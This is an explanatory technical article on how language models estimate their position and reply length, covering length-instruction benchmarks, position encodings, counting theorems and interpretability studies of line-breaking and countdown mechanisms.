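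In June 2026, Zhan, Hu and colleagues asked 13 models for answers of exactly five, eight, ten or 12 words (*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*). Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, with 82.3% of its answers at the exact length. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, was exact in 62.7%, only nine points more than the much older GPT-4o mini. The average across 11 of the models was 49.5%. The researchers left out the other two, both Gemini models, because their saved answers were so short that the data collection may have been faulty. The best models of December 2026 are newer than any in this test.

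Most misses were small, and the average error was 0.71 words. When the instruction allowed 8 to 12 words, six of the models stayed within that range 89.4% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time, although it hit exact targets only 58.3% of the time. A cap of 120 tokens per reply left little room to draft and count as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in LIFEBench.

The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. In a second run, average accuracy was 49.2% with "Answer using exactly N words" but 18.7% with "Use no word count except N", which requires the same thing. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 80.7% to 24.0%. Five people who judged the instructions took the second wording to mean an exact count in 90% of cases, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain a drop this large. The wording presumably doesn't change a model's ability to count to ten, so a low score on a length test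 can reflect how the model handles the instruction as well as how well it counts.

For longer texts, *MA-Bench* (2026) provides figures on some of the newest models. They wrote planning briefs with a limit of 3,000 words, and the benchmark recorded how long each brief was before cutting it:

| Model | Briefs | Average words | Shortest and longest | Briefs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
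| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 2,090 | 1,638 to 2,569 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 |

Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra's MA-Bench briefs averaged 7,084 words, and the longest had 8,728. In LIFEBench, GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 English words when asked for 8,192. The tasks differ, and the MA-Bench briefs had no exact target, but models can now write replies of several thousand words.

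The comparison also makes GPT-6 Astra's result with the limit more informative than most of LIFEBench's "at most" scores, because it shows that the model would otherwise have written more than twice the limit. With the limit, the model cut its briefs by two-thirds, so its instructions presumably mentioned the 3,000 words. All 50 of these briefs fell within a range of 358 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote less, going from 5,898 words without the limit to 2,111 with it.

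Both models stopped well below 3,000 words, so they may have planned a shorter brief from the start instead of counting towards the limit. The lengths alone don't show which they did.

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went over the limit in almost every brief. Under LIFEBench's formula for "at most" instructions, a brief of Claude Opus 5's average length would score about 65, and one of Gemini 3.8 Flash's average length about 22. GPT-4o averaged 97 on those instructions in 2025, but it rarely wrote enough to exceed the higher limits. A 3,000-word limit is a much harder test for a model that tends to write 5,000 words or more.

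## Does a transformer have the information it needs to know its position?

A transformer almost always has enough information to estimate its position in a text, though often not to the exact token. Most designs include a position encoding, which gives the network information about token order. Causal attention, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, also provides information about position, even in a model with no position encoding.

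Position here means the number of tokens since the start of the context, including the prompt. To estimate how many tokens it has written, a model also has to identify where its reply began.

### What position encodings supply

An attention head turns the current token's vector into a query, q, and the vector of each token it can attend to into a key, k. The score for a pair is the dot product q · k, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. Without a position encoding, a token's key in the first layer is the same at every position, so its score doesn't depend on where it is in the text.

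Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with absolute position encodings. Before the first layer, the network adds a vector p(t) to the vector of the token at position t:

input at position t = token vector + p(t)

One version learns a separate p(t) for each position during training. GPT-3 used it. This identifies every position exactly, but the model has no vector for positions beyond the last one it trained on. The other version calculates p(t) from sine and cosine waves:

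sin(ωt) and cos(ωt), for values of ω from 1 down to about 1/10,000

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that the fastest wave in a sinusoidal position encoding repeats every 2π (about 6.3) tokens and the slowest roughly every 63,000. The fastest sine is −0.47 at position 500 and −1.00 at position 501, which easily distinguishes the two positions. At position 544 it is −0.48, nearly the same as at 500, but slower waves distinguish the two. Vaswani and colleagues found that learned and sinusoidal encodings gave nearly identical results.

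Most current models use rotary encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers. It takes the coordinates of each query and key in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with R(a) standing for a rotation by angle a, the score for a query at position t and a key at position i is

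score = (R(θt) q) · (R(θi) k) = q · R(θ(i − t)) k

Position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. With θ = 0.1, tokens at positions 500 and 490 get rotations of 50 and 49 radians, and tokens at 100 and 90 get rotations of 10 and 9. The difference is one radian in both cases, so the same query and key get the same score.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed a simpler scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with distance:

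score = q · k − m(t − i)

Each head has its own fixed m, ranging from 1/2 to 1/256 in a layer with eight heads. With m = 1/2, a token ten places back has 5 subtracted from its score, which divides its weight by about 150 relative to the current token. With m = 1/256, only 0.04 is subtracted. Like rotary encoding, ALiBi supplies distances rather than absolute positions.

An encoding can also fail on texts longer than those in training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,024-token stretches, mostly of computer code. They then measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where 1 is perfect. These are the results on files of 1,750 to 2,000 tokens:

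| Encoding | Perplexity with 1,024 tokens of context | With 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 2.39 | 2,054 |
| ALiBi | 2.48 | 4.11 |
| None | 2.44 | 4.58 |

Developers have since modified rotary encoding to handle longer texts, but the result is still a reason to expect models to estimate position less accurately at lengths that were rare or absent in training. The table also shows that a model with no position encoding did about as well as the others within its training length.

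### Position from causal attention alone

Attention computes weighted averages, and an average doesn't preserve the number of items averaged. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with neither a position encoding nor causal attention cannot count. Such a transformer gives the zeros in "10" and "1100" identical representations, because half the digits in both are ones.

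With causal attention, the number of tokens a head can attend to grows by one at each step. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a single layer can use this to recover the absolute position. Their construction works like this:

1. The text begins with a special start token.
2. One head gives every token the same score. At position t there are t tokens to attend to, so each gets a weight of 1/t.
3. The content that the head copies is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token.

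The head's output at position t is therefore

(1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + … + (1/t) × 0 = 1/t

The average is 1/t at position t, which is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.002 at position 500. The layer's feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token's vector separately, can then convert 1/t into t if it is wide enough. This works because the start token occurs exactly once. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that instructions at the start of a prompt can play the same role as the start token.

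The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that trained models do learn position information. Their largest model without positional encodings had 1.3 billion parameters and a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for an otherwise identical model with learned positions and 12.51 for one with ALiBi. Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from the hidden states. In the model without positional encodings, the first layer held no position information. Within four layers the probes could estimate position, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as on the model with learned positions. They were more accurate near the start of a text than later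 on.

Causal attention seems to be responsible. Haviv and colleagues also trained models whose tokens could attend in both directions. Without a position encoding, these models had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with each of the three encodings. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that positions can be predicted from the hidden states of an untrained causal transformer, with random weights and random vectors as input. So some position information comes from the architecture itself.

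However, causal attention does not fully replace a positional encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on data whose useful information tended to be in particular places. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favour either end of the sequence, while a causal model with no encoding learned to favour only the beginning. This fits the 1/t signal, which falls from 1 to 0.5 between the first two positions but hardly changes between positions 500 and 501.

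Rotary models also recover absolute position, even though their scores depend only on distance. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, explain how. To turn scores into weights, the softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens so far, and that sum has one more term at each position. If f(d) is the score at distance d, the weight on a token at distance d is

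exp(f(d)) ÷ [exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(t − 1))]

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator also depends on t. If distant tokens have low scores, each new term adds little to the denominator, so the effect of position fades as the text grows.

Ruscio and colleagues tested small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 256-token passages from Wikipedia. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, absolute position explained an extra 30% of the variation in attention at the first five positions, but only 0.3% after the first 200. When they let tokens attend in both directions, the average effect shrank to between 9% and 35% of its original size, depending on the model. The remaining effect came from position information already in the hidden states. These figures measure how much position affects attention, so a hidden state could still contain a good estimate of position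 that has little influence on where the heads attend.

### How exact the signal is

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. This limits how much the 1/t signal can convey. Near 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/65,536 apart, or about 0.000015. The weights at two neighbouring positions are much closer together than that:

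1/500 = 0.002000

1/501 = 0.001996

They differ by 0.000004, about a quarter of the spacing, and both round to the same number. The weights 1/499 and 1/502 round to it as well, so the head's output is the same at four positions in a row. The first two positions to share a value are 190 and 191, and the groups grow from there:

| Position | Positions with the same rounded weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 only |
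| 500 | 499 to 502 |
| 5,000 | 4,982 to 5,005 |
| 100,500 | 100,163 to 100,764 |

Multiplying the signal by 1,000 would not separate the positions, because the spacing of bfloat16 numbers grows in proportion to their size. The signal can also disappear if it is added to a larger number. Near 1 the spacing is about 0.008, so adding 0.002 to a coordinate that holds 1 leaves it at 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction avoids this loss by reserving an empty coordinate for the signal.

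A model can do better by combining heads. Suppose a second head attends to the start token strongly enough to give it a weight of 100/(t + 99) at position t. This weight rounds to the same number at positions 499 to 501 but to a different one at 502, so the two heads together can distinguish some positions where the first head's weights round to the same number. Higher precision would also help. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights at neighbouring positions stay distinct into the millions of tokens, although the model would lose that precision again if it stored its hidden states in bfloat16.

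With a single head that spreads its attention evenly, rounding makes the position uncertain by up to about 0.4% in either direction. When the prompt is short, that is too small to explain misses like GPT-4o's in LIFEBench, which averaged 12% on targets of 1,024 words.

### What the theorems on counting prove

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder task than tracking position. The model receives a sequence and must count how many times the last token appears in it. For "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is four. The results depend on the length of the sequence (n), the vocabulary size (m), and the number of coordinates in each token's vector (d).

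If d is at least m, a single layer can solve the task exactly. Every token type gets its own coordinate, so an average over the text works as a histogram. If m is at least 2d, the vectors have to overlap, and the histogram method's error on some texts grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

A second method works with far fewer coordinates. The last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, which the feed-forward part converts into c. But Yehudai and colleagues prove that for exact counts up to n, the width of the feed-forward part must grow in proportion to n. A network of fixed size therefore cannot use this method to count exactly in arbitrarily long texts.

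They also prove a limit for networks with any number of layers, L. There is always a sequence of N + 1 tokens on which the error is at least

N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)^L × R ÷ (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here H is the number of heads, R limits the size of the token vectors, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and feed-forward parts can magnify differences between vectors. The proof takes the two token types with the most similar vectors. A network that can only magnify their difference by a limited amount must produce almost the same output for both, even when one occurs N times and the other doesn't.

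The limit is weak for models of realistic size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 4,096 coordinates, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.0028. Even if H K₁ K₂ and R are both 1, the formula gives N/2 − 355, which is negative for texts shorter than about 710 tokens. If the model has 32 heads and 32 layers, and K₁, K₂ and R are still 1, the subtracted term is larger than the length of any text.

Yehudai and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that counting is difficult in practice. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 50 tokens, and errors rose sharply on longer ones. They also asked four open models with roughly two to four billion parameters for an immediate count. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did better but also declined. The researchers attribute the decline to the architecture, but they did not test frontier models. o3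 did much better in TASE, probably because it could reason first.

Barbero and colleagues prove a different kind of limit by comparing a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As n grows, the final hidden states for the two sequences become arbitrarily close. At some length, the difference is too small for the number format to represent, so the model has to give the same answer for both sequences and miscounts at least one of them.

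The proof assumes that the size of the vectors is limited and that the effect of the position encoding vanishes with distance. It also requires the last token to have the same input vector in both sequences, which learned absolute positions would prevent. In Gemma 7B, the collapse came close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated ones. The collapse took longer with varied digits, and commas after every third digit kept the hidden states distinct in a copying task. Barbero and colleagues also give an example without collapse, in which the attention weights for 1010… and 0101… stay different at any length. Ordinary prose is much more like the varied sequences than like a string of ones.

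### Why an approximate position is still possible

The vocabulary problem mostly goes away when a model tracks position, because every token counts equally. The model only has to distinguish the start token from the rest, rather than one token type from 100,000 others.

Converting 1/t into t is also much easier when the answer can be approximate. A curve made of 26 straight-line segments can stay within 5% of the right value up to 100,000 tokens, which takes roughly 26 feed-forward units. Exact counts would need a number of units proportional to 100,000. Some of the 26 segments would be extremely steep, which requires large weights. But a model that has to stop near token 500 only needs to detect when 1/t falls below about 0.002, without converting it into t.

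Barbero and colleagues' theorem compares texts that differ by one token, but lengths that are further apart are easier to distinguish. Bfloat16 has 128 numbers for every doubling in size, so the weights 1/200 and 1/400 are 128 steps apart. A model could therefore fail to distinguish 500 tokens from 501 and still easily distinguish 200 from 400.

Another argument against transformers being able to count is that counting has to proceed one step at a time. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a recurrent network can update a counter at every token, while a transformer performs only a fixed number of sequential steps, set by its number of layers. If each token's count had to come from the previous token's count in a lower layer, a model with 32 layers could add one only 32 times. The 1/t signal avoids this problem because one head computes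 it from all the tokens at once. A model can also write its count into the text, so that each number becomes input for the next step.

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 gives different answers depending on the assumptions, especially about precision. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express any property that combines polynomial inequalities in the token counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is larger than the number of b's. Earlier results covered only linear comparisons.

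*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that a transformer with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over texts of unlimited length. Many results instead let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length. But the fixed-precision limit can be very high. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the number of tokens with a non-zero attention weight cannot exceed 1 divided by the smallest positive number in the format, which is about 10^40 tokens for bfloat16. Starting at token 190, rounding merges neighbouring positions, but it would not reduce an evenly spread head's weights to zero in any real text.

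These results concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes rounding in its proofs to make them more realistic, but still concludes that its result for one class of pattern-recognition tasks overestimates what transformers learn. The theory therefore allows for an approximate sense of position, but only measurements on trained models can establish how good it is.

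### From position to the length of the reply

Suppose the prompt has 3,000 tokens and the model has written 500. It is at position 3,500 and has to subtract 3,000 to get the length of its reply. It can find the boundary because chat systems insert a marker where the model's turn begins. If the marker's hidden state contains an estimate of its own position, later tokens can retrieve that estimate through attention.

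Subtraction magnifies the relative error. If each position estimate is off by up to 0.4%, the two estimates could be wrong by about 14 and 12 tokens, so the difference between them could be wrong by 26 tokens, or 5% of a 500-token reply. Longer prompts make this much worse. After a prompt of 100,200 tokens, an entire 500-token reply falls within the last group of positions in the table above, so the 1/t signal would be the same throughout the reply.

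A model could avoid the subtraction by measuring from the marker instead of from the start of the text. Suppose an earlier layer labels the tokens that belong to the reply, and a head spreads its attention evenly over those tokens and the marker. After 500 reply tokens, the marker's weight is 1/501, however long the prompt is. The head doesn't have to exclude the prompt perfectly. If each of 100,000 prompt tokens has an attention score 10 below that of the reply tokens, the marker's weight becomes about 1/505.5, an error of less than 1%.

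Rotary encoding and ALiBi are well suited to this because they encode the distance between tokens, and the distance from the marker to the current token is the length of the reply so far. In an ALiBi head with slope m = 1/256, the marker's penalty is about 1.95 after 500 tokens and 3.9 after 1,000. The count has to start before any reasoning tokens if the limit is an output cap, but after them if the limit is a 500-word answer.

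A limit in words also requires converting between tokens and words. When asked for 500 words, the model could assume the average of 0.75 words per token and stop at about 670 tokens. If the reply has only 0.65 words per token, it will be about 435 words long, 13% too short.

It could also count words directly, with a head that attends only to the marker and to tokens that begin a word. After w words, the marker's weight would be 1/(w + 1), however many tokens each word takes. These tokens are mostly easy to recognise in English, because most of them begin with a space. But looking for a space would miss the first word of "tiktoken is great!", and it would not work in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

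In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B came much closer to word targets than to token targets, so it probably doesn't get its word counts by converting an accurate token count. If it did, its errors on word targets should have been at least as large as its errors on token targets, unless it misinterpreted the word "token" in the request.

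## How does a model count when it counts well?

Language models are good at breaking lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails or court rulings. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and is the most detailed account so far of a model tracking length against a limit. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and starts a new line if the next word will not fit.

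The study covers lines of up to 150 characters, or about 37 tokens. Researchers have since found related mechanisms in open models, including one that helps a model end a sentence at a requested word count. A 2,000-token limit is much harder for this kind of mechanism to meet.

### Inferring the width

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, fitting as many whole words as possible on each line. The text doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

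In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the line width is 50 characters. Two finished lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

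The earlier lines give only a range for the width. The first has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. A 51-character line could therefore just fit, and the model gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's starting vector encodes its length in characters. Attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a rough character count for the line. For the first few tokens after a newline, a counting head attends to the newline. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens and then attends to the previous four to eight.

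In effect, the head estimates the number of tokens since the newline and multiplies it by an average token length of about four characters. It then adjusts the result up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Its estimate stops growing once it no longer attends to the newline, so one head can cover only part of a line. Several heads with different ranges cover the rest, and their outputs add up to a count.

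R-squared measures how much of the variation in the true count an estimate accounts for, with 1 being perfect. Five heads in the first layer reach 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. A linear probe on the full hidden states after the second layer, which the researchers number layer 1, reaches 0.985. Another probe, which picks one of the 150 possible counts, is typically off by about 5 characters. This is consistent with the linear probe's result, since an R-squared of 0.985 also implies an error of about 5 for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150.

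### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. The researchers also used an automatic method to break the hidden states into features, which are patterns that each respond to something specific in the text. Ten features track the character count. One responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another to roughly 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges widen at higher counts, so the estimate is coarser towards the end of a long line.

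A curve allows comparisons that a single number does not. If the count and the width were single numbers, an attention head's dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 would score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100, even though the wider line has far more room left. No fixed threshold on this score could detect that a line is nearly full.

On a circle, the comparison works. In a simplified version, the count i and the width k become

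count: (cos ωi, sin ωi)

width: (cos ωk, sin ωk)

A head that rotates the count forward by e characters then computes

score = cos(ω(k − i − e))

The score is highest when exactly e characters are left, whatever the width. Rotary encoding compares token positions in the same way.

A single circle can't provide both range and precision, however. If it makes one turn every 150 characters, a difference of 5 characters from the best match lowers the score by only 2%. With one turn every 50 characters, the same difference lowers it by 19%, but the score is then the same with 5 characters left as with 55. Six dimensions can provide both because they have room for slow and fast turns together.

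### Comparing the count with the width

The hidden state at each newline contains the length of the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this length with the current count. They rotate the two curves so that a head attends most strongly to the newline when the count is slightly below the length. Because the attention score depends on the difference between the count and the length, the same head works for narrow and wide text.

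The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so that head alone can't distinguish the two cases. The other heads' outputs change most where the first head's output changes little, and the sum of all the outputs distinguishes every value in the range that matters.

Late in the network, the hidden states contain both the space left and the length of the likely next word. These lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. In the aluminum example, 8 characters are left and the word needs 9 with its space, so it does not fit. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it scored an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a place that needs a newline above one that does not 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from wrong guesses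 about the next word.

This check seems to cover only the most likely next word. The model could in principle shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit, but Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that it does.

### Evidence that the model uses the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues first erased the main directions of the count curve from the hidden states in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere.

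They then altered the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average hidden state for the true count at the last two tokens of the line and adding the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar change to its estimate of the remaining space also affected the newline prediction. These experiments are strong evidence that the count affects the model's output.

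Some inputs disrupt the count. The string @@ appears in git diffs, which list changes to code, and a line count there may have to start from @@ instead of the newline. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line length, heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to the @@, and the newline prediction broke down.

The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the most likely token. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, such as >> and }}. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to lower the probability of the next one more. The model's count therefore depends on learned cues about where to start, and an unusual input can make the count wrong.

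Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, how it allows for errors in its own count, or how it handles text whose width changes.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models, using web text wrapped at 150 characters:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | R-squared of best probe | Best layer |
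|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Size does not explain the differences, since Pythia-410m does far better than the largest GPT-2 model, which has several times as many parameters. T-Tech suggests that training data and exposure to formatted text matter more. In most of the models, three dimensions capture at least 94% of the variation between average hidden states, while in Claude 3.5 Haiku six dimensions capture 95%. The count is also easiest to read in somewhat later layers than in Haiku. These results show where the information is, but T-Tech did not test whether the models use it.

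*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) ran that test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average hidden states lie on a helix-like shape. Erasing the shape's three main dimensions raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Erasing three random dimensions had no effect.

Llama broke lines 13.5 characters too early on average across widths of up to 300 characters. The error was larger at greater widths, and it was 32.9 characters after only one to three finished lines, so part of the problem is probably a poor estimate of the width. Further training on widths of up to 150 characters cut the average error to 4.6 characters.

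Todd and colleagues also trained the model to bring its count closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where newlines belong. This reduced the error to 7.3 characters. But copying the improved helix values into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must have changed more than the helix.

The helix also fits well only over a limited range. It accounts for 69% of the variation in the relevant dimensions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extends to 300. The curve does not make a second turn in the three dimensions the researchers examined, so the count may still be present at 300 in another form. However, Llama's larger errors on wide lines suggest that its count is less reliable at that length.

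Other kinds of counting produce this structure only sometimes. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) found simple curves for table columns and bracket nesting depth in small Gemma and Qwen models. Indentation in code needed two or three dimensions, and the size of written numbers formed no orderly curve. So the clean curve for line length doesn't mean that every quantity a model can estimate has one.

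To study how the count curve develops, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, ICML 2026). The model's accuracy improved abruptly at about the time the curve formed. Erasing the count directions had no effect early in training, but it damaged the newline predictions more and more as the curve approached its final shape.

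The abrupt change resembles an escape from a saddle point, a region where training makes little progress until it reaches a direction that reduces the loss. Starting from smaller random weights made the change slower. The experiment used synthetic text and a model built for this one task, so it does not show when a large model acquires the skill.

### Counting down to a requested length

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) provides the best evidence that the mechanism extends beyond line breaks. Llama 3.1 70B received requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets below 11 words, almost every sentence had the right length. For 24-word targets, the median error was just under four words.

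The model collects the target length at the token "-word" in the request. Three attention heads at layer 18 read it from that token while the model writes. One head's output is strongest early in the sentence, another's in the middle, and the third's just before the end. Their combined output rises steadily as the sentence approaches the target length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

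To test whether the model uses the stored length, the researchers copied hidden states at "-word" from a request for a shorter sentence into a request for a longer one. The required last word then became much more likely at the shorter length. This worked for layers up to 18 and mostly failed for later ones, which fits the idea that the heads have read the length by then.

The model also uses lengths that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end at about the same length. It stores this length at the character that closes each string, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores a line's width at the newline. Replacing the hidden states at those characters with ones from shorter strings made the model predict a shorter third string. The countdown heads compare the target length with the current position using the same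 kind of aligned curves as in Claude.

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text and chats for places where the countdown signal was strong, and found it near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haikus. The mechanism is evidently not specific to newlines. But the controlled experiments covered only sentences of a few dozen words at most and strings of up to 50 characters. In the sentence task, the heads also counted towards a required last word, not towards the end token.

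### Lines compared with a 2,000-token reply

A request for 2,000 tokens resembles line breaking in some ways. The count could start at the marker that opens the model's turn, as it starts at the newline in line breaking. The number in the request could supply the target, as "-word" does for Llama. An output cap normally provides no target, because the model does not receive it.

But a 2,000-token reply is more than 50 times as long as a 150-character line, and the counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku would stop registering new tokens long before the reply ended. A model would need heads with a much wider range, or another signal such as the 1/t average from the previous section.

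Even if the mechanism could stretch to 2,000 tokens, it would lose precision. An error of 5 characters in 150 is about 3%, and the same relative error in 2,000 tokens would be about 67 tokens, or two to four sentences. That would be good enough for many purposes, but Llama made larger errors on wide lines, which is a reason to expect worse. Exact counting seems to fail well before 2,000. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a prompt, and none stayed reliably exact beyond 627.

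Line breaking is also much easier to learn than a token limit. Wrapped text is common in emails, source code and scanned documents. An earlier analysis that Gurnee and colleagues cite found line breaking among the 400 main skills of a model with only 70 million parameters. Text wrapped at 80 characters has a newline about every 20 tokens, so 2,000 tokens of it contain about 100 newlines. During training, the model gets feedback on each of them and on every token where a newline would be wrong. A 2,000-token reply ends only once, and ordinary documents do not end because they have reached 2,000 tokens, so they give a model little opportunity to learn such a limit.

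Every newline also resets the count, so an error on one line does not carry over to the next. A long reply has no automatic reset, but a model can create its own by numbering sections or inserting markers. In LIFEBench, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spaced their markers accurately when they had to insert one every 100 words. A short-range count that restarts at each marker could explain this, although nobody has traced the mechanism in those models.

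A newline can go between almost any two words, and the text then continues as before, so the model needs to detect the end of the line only when a few words of space are left. But a reply can end well only after its content is complete. A model that first detects a 2,000-token limit a few words away has no room left to finish an argument or write a conclusion.

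## Do a model's hidden states record how much it has written and how much is left?

Hidden states contain information about both, but probes estimate the number of tokens left much less accurately than the number written. In short summaries, probes can read the number written almost exactly from a model's second layer. On grade-school maths problems, where an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 227 tokens on average, a probe's estimate of the tokens left was off by about 37. Researchers don't yet know whether models rely on this information to end an ordinary reply.

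The number of tokens left is harder to estimate than the number written, because the text so far determines the number written, while the number left also depends on tokens the model hasn't sampled yet. Suppose two sampled replies to the same prompt share their first 100 tokens, and then one ends after 20 more and the other after 80. The hidden states at token 100 are identical, so a probe has to give the same estimate for both.

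### Tokens written

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B at the first and last tokens of its replies to 100 LIFEBENCH prompts, which had target lengths of 128 to 512 words. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's 28 layers to predict the reply's actual length.

At the last token, the probe tests whether the hidden states contain the length of the finished reply. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true length from about layer 2 onwards. At the first token, the model has written almost nothing, so the probe must predict the length. It could barely do so in the early layers, but its accuracy rose sharply around layer 10. The pattern was similar in versions the researchers had trained to follow length instructions.

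They interpret the last-token result as a running count that the model keeps from its earliest layers, but position in the context could produce the same result. The last token's position is the length of the prompt plus the length of the reply, so if the prompts are about equally long, position nearly determines the reply's length. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens and prompt lengths have one of 30, position and reply length have a correlation of 0.98. If the standard deviation for prompts were 300, the correlation would be 0.45. The experiment has no control for position, and other probes have also found position information in the first few layers.

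The first-token result has a similar problem, because the prompt states the target length. Qwen2.5-7B presumably writes more when a user asks for 512 words than for 128, so a probe that only detects the requested number would predict the reply's length fairly well, even if the model has planned nothing.

Position is a less likely explanation for the results in *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025). Moon, Choi and colleagues asked Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models to shorten a sentence by leaving out its less important words. They recorded the outputs of different parts of each model at every step, then trained a small neural network to use these outputs to predict the step number, counting from the first token of the summary. Predictions from the output of the second layer's attention heads had an R-squared between 0.94 and 0.99 for nearly every model and prompt.

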